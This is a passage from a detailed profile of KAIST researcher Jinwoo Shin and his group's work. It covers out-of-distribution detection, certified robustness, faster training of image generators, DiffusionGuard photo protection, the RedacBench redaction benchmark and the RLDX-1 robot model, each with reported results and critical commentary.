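These were record scores in 2018, but they depended on favorable tuning. Lee and colleagues set the noise level and layer weights using 1,000 images from each familiar and each unfamiliar collection, so the detector was tuned on the same kind of input it was meant to detect. They acknowledged that unfamiliar images might not be available in practice and repeated the tests after tuning on adversarial images instead. Many scores barely changed, but for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the catch rate fell from 90.9% to 56.6% on LSUN and from 91.9% to 41.9% on house numbers. ODIN did worse when tuned the same way, at 31.6% and 12.2%. Lee and colleagues also remarked that their detector tuned without unfamiliar images beat ODIN tuned with them, but their results include exceptions, such as this ResNet on house numbers, where ODIN tuned with unfamiliar images caught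 62.7%.

The Mahalanobis distance also works poorly when new inputs resemble the training classes. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) took a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested it on photographs from CIFAR-10, which show similar things. The distance reached an AUROC of 74.9%, below the 80.1% of the plain softmax baseline.

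They traced the failure to features that don't help distinguish between classes. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar images look the same in 100 directions. Each direction adds about 1 to the squared distance, so together they add about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14 across images. If a new kind of object lies three standard deviations out in one informative direction, it adds 9, which is too little to stand out from that variation. Ren and colleagues' "relative" Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, regardless of class. The two distances are nearly equal in uninformative directions, so they cancel there.

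The AUROC rose to 81.0%, slightly above the baseline. On a test using bacterial-style sequences from a standard genomics benchmark, it rose from 53.1% to 69.0%. The relative distance does not always improve results. For a large pretrained network that Ren and colleagues trained further on CIFAR-100, the original distance scored 94.4% and the relative distance 93.1%. They suggested that such training had already removed most of the uninformative features.

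Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, questioned the Gaussian assumption because the length of the feature vector in many modern networks varies far more than a shared Gaussian would allow. The detector then accepts images with short feature vectors as familiar whatever they show, including pictures of a single plain colour. They therefore divided every feature vector by its length before any other computation. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers, this reduced the average share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) instead adjusts the covariance matrix, which raises the average AUROC on a set of similar-looking inputs from 68.8% to 79.8%.

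Most of this later work uses only the last layer's features. Müller and Hein note that the field has stopped combining layers, so the later results do not show how the full 2018 detector would perform.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection that would apply to any of these versions. It argues that being far away in feature space or hard to classify is not the same as being out-of-distribution. In an example from Kimin Lee's 2017 work on ensembles, a network that learns to separate frogs from roses may rely on colour alone and label a red apple a rose. Its features then place the apple among the roses, so the distance is small and no threshold can separate them. Li and colleagues argue that larger models, more data and training on examples of outliers do not remove the problem. The measured gains still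 stand, but a better distance formula can help only when the features preserve the relevant difference.

### CSI and rotated images

One response is to train features for detection from the start, which Shin's group had tried in *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020). *CSI* used contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar representations to versions of the same item and different ones to other items. The versions are usually crops, mirror images and colour changes. Researchers had avoided rotation because treating rotated copies as the same item made the representations worse for classification.

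CSI, short for "contrasting shifted instances", treats rotated copies of the same photograph as different items. It copies each photograph at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, then makes two random variants of each copy. The model learns to match the two variants of a copy and to separate them from everything else, including the other rotations of the same photograph. It also learns to predict the angle of rotation. A rotated photograph stands in for an unfamiliar input that is close to the real data.

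To score a new image, the method finds the most similar training image and multiplies the similarity by the length of the new image's representation, which tends to be larger for familiar inputs. It sums this score over the four rotations and adds a score from the angle predictor.

In the main test, the model trains on a single class, such as ships, and then has to tell new ships from the other classes. Tack and colleagues reported these average AUROC figures:

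| Collection | Best earlier method | CSI |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-100, in 20 broad classes | 79.8% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet-30 | 85.7% | 91.6% |

The treatment of rotation made a large difference on CIFAR-10. Ordinary contrastive learning scored 87.9%. Treating rotated copies as the same item lowered the score to 76.5%, while the full CSI method raised it to 94.3%. Whether rotation helps depends on the data. Textures look much the same at any angle, and on them rotation made detection worse, while added noise improved it.

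Tack and colleagues also found a fault in two widely used test sets, the resized LSUN and ImageNet images that Liang and colleagues had released. Incorrect resizing had left traces that made the images easy to spot. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes as familiar data, CSI's AUROC fell from 97.5% on the original LSUN set to 90.3% on a corrected version. The Mahalanobis tests of 2018 had also used LSUN and a subset of ImageNet. If those were the same files, some of the near-perfect scores may be due to the fault.

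### Certified robustness

A detector can miss an attack its designers did not foresee. Certified robustness is a guarantee that no change to an input below a stated size alters the classifier's answer. One way to obtain it is randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter had developed into a practical method in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

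R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, R is about 0.5. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, that allows an attacker to change every value by about 0.009, or one value by 0.5.

The certified radius is larger when the classifier gives the same answer to more noisy copies of an image. In *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020), Jeong and Shin therefore added a term to the training objective that penalises differences between the prediction for each noisy copy and the average prediction, and found that two copies per image were enough. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the average certified radius rose from 0.525 to 0.737, with wrong answers counted as zero, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 65.7% to 59.0%. A competing method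 that trained on adversarial examples reached an average radius of 0.717, but took 23.1 hours to train, compared with 8.7 hours for Jeong and Shin's method.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation. Jongheon Jeong and Shin used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to certify it, and each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. They warned that the gap between the theoretical guarantee and real attacks could create a false sense of security. They continued this work through 2023 and beyond. ML Anthology's *Shin, Jinwoo* also lists several papers on adversarial robustness that Shin wrote with Sung Ju Hwang, including one led by Jihoon Tack in 2022.

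### The AI graduate school and former students

Shin received tenure in June 2019 and won the College of Engineering's Technology Innovation Award that December. By June 2020, he had also joined KAIST's Graduate School of AI, now the Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI. His paper with Jeong that month listed both that school and the School of Electrical Engineering, while his 2017 work with Kimin Lee had listed only electrical engineering. KAIST does not give a date for the appointment in its news, but reports that he became an endowed chair professor in March 2020 and a full professor in September 2022. He won KAIST's Global Research Cooperation Award in December 2023.

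Twelve former members of his group, the Algorithmic Intelligence Laboratory, are professors in South Korea, according to ALIN Lab's *Members*. Kimin Lee, Insu Han and Sungsoo Ahn are at KAIST, and Jeong and Sejun Park are at Korea University. Jungseul Ok, Tae-Hyun Oh and Jaeho Lee, a former postdoctoral researcher, are at POSTECH. The others are Jaehyung Kim at Yonsei, Hankook Lee at Sungkyunkwan, Sukmin Yun at Hanyang's ERICA campus and Hyeryung Jang at Dongguk.

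Jeong has stayed closest to the subject of this period. He leads the Trustworthy AI Lab at Korea University and lists AI safety as his research interest on the lab's *Professor* page. His thesis under Shin, on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in smoothed classifiers, won the KAIST College of Engineering's best dissertation award in 2024. Kimin Lee returned to KAIST after working at Berkeley and Google Research. His work there without Shin includes a 2025 paper with Ahn and others on the safety of language model agents.

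## Generative models, robots and public statements (2024 to 2026)

Since 2024, Shin's group has worked mainly on language models and on systems that generate images, video and robot movements. On 10 January 2026, KAIST's publication list had 30 peer-reviewed conference papers from the group for 2025, and Shin is an author of 26. The record for 2026 is still incomplete. On 7 July, ML Anthology listed four papers with Shin's name, all at ICLR, and the website of Dongyoung Kim, a KAIST graduate student who works with him, lists a fifth. In September the lab announced on its KAIST page that it had eight papers at NeurIPS 2026, but did not give their titles.

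| Subject | 2025 | 2026 (ICLR only) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models and agents | 13 | 1 |
| Image recognition, 3D vision and general learning methods | 6 | 0 |
| Image and video generation | 5 | 1 |
| Robots | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 26 | 5 |

Some papers could go in more than one row. For example, a paper on generating molecules from text counts here as language. Five papers are too few to establish a trend towards robots, although Shin's work with a robotics company also suggests one. Since 2020 he has published with Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist at Berkeley, mostly on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Younggyo Seo co-wrote most of those papers and two of the three robot papers from 2026.

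### Faster training for image generators

In *Representation Alignment for Generation* (2024), Yu, Kwak and colleagues found a way to train image generators in far fewer steps. Shin and Saining Xie of New York University jointly supervised the work, and ICLR 2025 chose it as one of 213 oral presentations from 11,672 submissions.

The generators in question learn to remove noise. Training mixes an image x with random noise ε in a proportion t:

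x_t = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

The network takes the mixture as input and must predict ε − x, the direction from the image to the noise. Suppose one value in the image is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25. The mixture is then 0.5 and the correct prediction is −1.2. Subtracting 0.25 × (−1.2) from 0.5 recovers the original 0.8. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and takes many small steps of this kind.

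A network has to work out what a noisy picture shows before it can fill in the details, and it learns to do so slowly. Yu and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could identify objects from the internal representations of SiT-XL, a standard generator. Even after 7 million training steps, these representations were well behind those of DINOv2, a vision model that had learned from unlabelled images. They therefore used DINOv2 as a teacher:

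1. DINOv2 receives the clean image and returns a list of numbers, yₙ, for each small patch n.
2. The generator receives the noisy version. A small extra network converts its representation of each patch, taken from the eighth of 28 layers, into a list zₙ of the same length.
3. Training rewards similarity between the two lists, in addition to accurate noise removal:

L = L_denoise − λ · (1/N) Σ sim(yₙ, zₙ)

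Here N is the number of patches and λ sets the weight of the new term. DINOv2 plays no part once training is over.

Yu and colleagues measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. SiT-XL reached 7.9 after 400,000 steps with alignment, compared with 8.3 after 7 million steps without it. The paper's figure of 17.5 times faster training comes from this comparison. For DiT-XL, an older design, the speedup was about eightfold.

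Final quality improved too. With guidance, a standard technique that pushes each picture towards the requested category, FID fell from 2.06 to 1.80. The paper's best figure, 1.42, also depends on applying guidance during only part of the process, so it is not directly comparable with 2.06. The speed-up is measured only in the generator's own steps, which leaves out the computation used to train DINOv2. That matters little to anyone who can download DINOv2, but part of the speed-up comes from work others had already done.

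In a 24-layer version, moving the alignment from layer 8 to layer 16, which aligned more of the network, made the representations more useful for identifying objects but worsened FID from 10.0 to 12.1. Yu and colleagues suggest that the later layers need to be left unaligned so that they can capture fine detail.

### Protecting photographs from AI editing

Better generators also make it easier to fake photographs. An attacker can mark a celebrity's face as the part to keep, type a description of an arrest, and have an "inpainting" model draw the rest. *DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial attack intended to make such edits fail. Shin wrote the paper with a group that included Xie and two of his own former students, Jongheon Jeong and Kimin Lee. In their method, the owner of a photograph adds faint noise to it before publishing, and the noise disrupts the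 editing model.

Ordinary image generators sketch the outlines first and add details later. Choi and colleagues noticed that inpainting models produce a recognisable face at the very first step, probably because they have learned to copy the part of the picture they must keep. The defence therefore attacks that step alone. It looks for the noise δ that makes the model's first prediction as large as possible:

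maximise ‖ε_θ(x_T, M, x + δ)‖², with no value in δ larger than η

In this formula, x is the photograph, M is the mask that marks the area to keep, x_T is the random starting noise and ε_θ is the model's prediction. In the main tests, η is 16/255, about 6% of the brightness range. Because the defender can't know which mask an attacker will draw, the method also shrinks the outline of its own mask by random amounts while it searches for δ.

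The test set has 42 pictures, 32 of them celebrity portraits. Each comes with five masks and ten editing instructions, which makes 2,100 edits. Choi and colleagues computed the noise with one mask and then tested it with all five. The scores below measure how closely an edit followed the instruction, so a lower score means better protection. PhotoGuard was the strongest earlier defence.

| Attacker's mask | No protection | PhotoGuard | DiffusionGuard |
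|---|---|---|---|
| The mask used to compute the noise | 24.40 | 21.17 | 18.95 |
| The four other masks | 24.29 | 23.30 | 21.84 |

When the mask changed, DiffusionGuard lost more than half of its effect, while PhotoGuard lost more than two thirds. By another measure of protection, DiffusionGuard achieved in 11 seconds of computing what PhotoGuard achieved in 90. It kept its lead after JPEG compression, cropping and a noise-removal tool, and also worked against a newer version of the editing model.

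An attacker who knows about the noise can still try stronger ways to remove it. *GuardDoor* (2025) reports that PhotoGuard begins to fail after JPEG compression or after DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean the image, and argues that protective noise in general has this weakness. It proposes retraining part of the editing model so that it won't edit marked pictures. This requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model, whereas a photograph's owner can use DiffusionGuard alone. DiffusionGuard's main tests used two Stable Diffusion inpainting models, but editing tools have changed, and *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey, lists newer defences for image-to-video models and for editors built on diffusion transformers. I would treat DiffusionGuard as a way to make casual fakes harder to produce, not as protection against a determined attacker.

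### Removing secrets from text

Shin's other recent work on misuse concerns private information. A language model can infer a person's employer or health from text that never states them, so deleting names is not enough to protect privacy. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tests whether models can remove sensitive information while leaving the rest of a text intact.

The benchmark has 514 texts: 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, and 36 student essays. A language model and two human annotators broke them into 8,053 propositions, each a single fact that a reader could infer. They also wrote 187 security policies, such as one that keeps instructors' names confidential, and marked which propositions each policy forbids.

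In one Enron email, Phillip Allen asks for help financing a 134-unit apartment complex in San Marcos. The annotators drew ten propositions from the email, including the location and the closing date for the land. If a policy makes four of the ten sensitive, and a model's rewrite removes three of those four along with two of the other six, the security score is 3/4 (75%) and the utility score is 4/6 (67%).

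Jeon and colleagues tested eleven models with two basic methods. The first, masking, deletes sensitive words and phrases. The second prompts the model to rewrite the text without the forbidden information, and can be repeated on its own output. Each cell below gives security first and utility second.

| Method | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 38.9% / 80.2% | 41.8% / 75.8% | 44.6% / 78.3% | 51.6% / 72.8% |
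| One rewrite | 72.3% / 48.7% | 63.4% / 57.2% | 59.5% / 68.6% | 63.5% / 59.1% |
| Two rewrites | 77.1% / 45.6% | 80.9% / 37.6% | 68.5% / 55.8% | 75.8% / 44.4% |

The rewriting that achieved the highest security score, 80.9%, still left about one sensitive fact in five and destroyed more than 60% of the harmless ones. More rounds of rewriting could partly make up for a weaker model. GPT-4.1-mini with seven rounds slightly outperformed GPT-5 with two. GPT-4.1-nano's security score fell from 64.1% to 55.2% when it received each text in short sections, because it lacked the later passages that made an earlier one sensitive.

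GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each fact could still be inferred. In checks, it wrongly rejected 1.45% of true propositions and wrongly accepted 2.62% of those whose evidence was gone. But the Enron and Clinton emails are famous, and a model that has memorized them may count a fact as still present after the rewrite has removed it. A stronger reader might also infer things that this judge missed. The models tested date from 2025, so the exact scores are already old. The trade-off between security and utility held for every model and method tested.

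### RLWRLD and a model for robot hands

Shin is also chief scientist of RLWRLD, a South Korean company that develops AI for robots. Its founder and chief executive is Junghee Ryu, who earlier founded the start-up investor FuturePlay, according to the World Economic Forum's *Junghee Ryu*. The company raised about 21 billion won ($15 million) in a seed round in April 2025. RLWRLD says on its recruiting page that this was the largest seed round in the history of Korean start-ups.

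In May 2026 the company and KAIST published a model called RLDX-1. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 authors. Shin is the last of them and one of three "research leads". He is affiliated with both RLWRLD and KAIST, as are all five project leads.

RLDX-1 is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and instructions and outputs robot movements. Kim and colleagues argue that earlier models of this type understand scenes well but do badly when a task depends on motion, memory or touch. Their design adds a component for each:

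1. A version of Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model, reads the instruction and four recent camera frames. An added module compares neighbouring parts of the frames to detect motion.
2. The model condenses what matters for acting into 64 "cognition tokens". A memory module keeps the last three sets of these.
3. A second network combines the tokens with the position of the robot's joints and, where sensors exist, with force and touch signals. Each kind of input has its own channel, and the channels exchange information at every layer.
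4. This network starts from random noise and turns it into a sequence of movements, 40 at a time on the main test robot. The method is the same kind of noise removal that the image generators use.

Training began with about 1.5 million recorded episodes from many robots, and took roughly 195 hours on 64 NVIDIA H200 processors. About 150,000 of the episodes were synthetic. For these, one model generated video of a robot at work and another inferred the robot's movements from it. The team then replayed the movements in a simulator and discarded those that did not match the video. In a separate simulated test, synthetic data raised the success rate from 41.0% to 50.1%.

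The main trial used ALLEX, an upper-body humanoid with five-fingered hands. Kim and colleagues compared RLDX-1 with π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, after training all three on each task. There were four tasks:

- **Conveyor:** pick a box off a moving belt at four speeds, two of them absent from training. RLDX-1 succeeded 87.5% of the time, GR00T 50.0% and π0.5 29.2%.
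- **Hidden object:** watch a person put an object into one of three boxes, then choose that box. RLDX-1 scored 91.7%, π0.5 33.3% and GR00T 29.2%.
- **Card:** slide a card to the edge of a table, pick it up and hand it over. RLDX-1 scored 97.2 out of 100, with partial credit for each stage.
- **Pouring:** pour balls from a pot into a cup until the cup reaches a set weight, then hand it forward. RLDX-1 scored 70.8, again with partial credit. Neither rival finished the task in any trial.

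The report's abstract gives RLDX-1 a "success rate" of 86.8% on ALLEX, against around 40% for GR00T and π0.5. The 86.8% figure averages two success rates and two partial-credit scores, so it doesn't measure precisely how often the robot finished a task. RLDX-1 still led on the two tasks with true success rates, averaging 89.6%, compared with 39.6% for GR00T and 31.3% for π0.5.

However, the tasks favour RLDX-1. A model without memory can only guess among three closed boxes, and the rivals scored about one in three. RLDX-1 also had force readings and an extra stage of training on recordings from ALLEX itself. The trial is good evidence that memory and force sensing help on tasks that need them, but weaker evidence that RLDX-1 is a better model in general.

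Results were closer in other tests. On a different humanoid, RLDX-1 moved a doll into a box in 12 of 24 trials, against 10 for π0.5 and 9 for GR00T. With a single robot arm, it inserted a plug into a hidden socket in 33.3% of trials, against 20.8% for π0.5. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, its average success rate was 32.1%, against 26.9% for GR00T, but it completed only 5.6% of the multi-step tasks it had not seen in training. Kim and colleagues cite π0.7, a newer model from April 2026, but do not compare RLDX-1 with it.

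Further practice can improve the model on a single task. A version trained only to imitate people needed an average of 12.7 twists to screw in a light bulb with ALLEX until it lit. Three rounds of reinforcement learning cut this to 4.1, better than the human operators who had supplied the demonstrations. The team released the model, and *Harness VLA* (2026) uses it as a fixed component that carries out kitchen tasks directed by a separate AI agent.

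### Honours, a new name and public statements

In 2024 South Korea's Minister of Science and ICT gave Shin the Choi Seok-Jeong Award, which honours people who develop or spread mathematics. According to KAIST, he received the Undang Distinguished Academic Award in 2025 for contributions to information and communications technology. He received his second endowed chair, the ICT Endowed Chair, the same year.

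His group, formerly the Algorithmic Intelligence Laboratory, is now the Algorithmic General Intelligence Laboratory (AGI-LAB). The lab's KAIST page gives no date or reason for the change and still describes the group's mission as the study of "advanced, intelligent algorithms" in scientific computing. The new name alone is little evidence of Shin's views on artificial general intelligence.

No interview, talk or column has come to light in which Shin gives his views on catastrophic AI risk, regulation or Korean AI policy, though one may well exist in Korean. The closest statements are in papers he co-wrote, and they concern specific kinds of misuse. DiffusionGuard, which he wrote with five others, accepts that skilled attackers may get around its method, and calls for "legal frameworks" and "regulatory measures" on image editing without proposing any. RedacBench, written with two co-authors,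 advises against fully automated redaction in medicine, law or finance "without rigorous human oversight". It also warns against a false sense of security, as Jeong and Shin did in 2020 about certified robustness.

On its recruiting page, RLWRLD makes much broader claims, calling itself a leader in "Physical AI" whose models will let robots perceive and reason "like humans". The page is company publicity and does not quote Shin.
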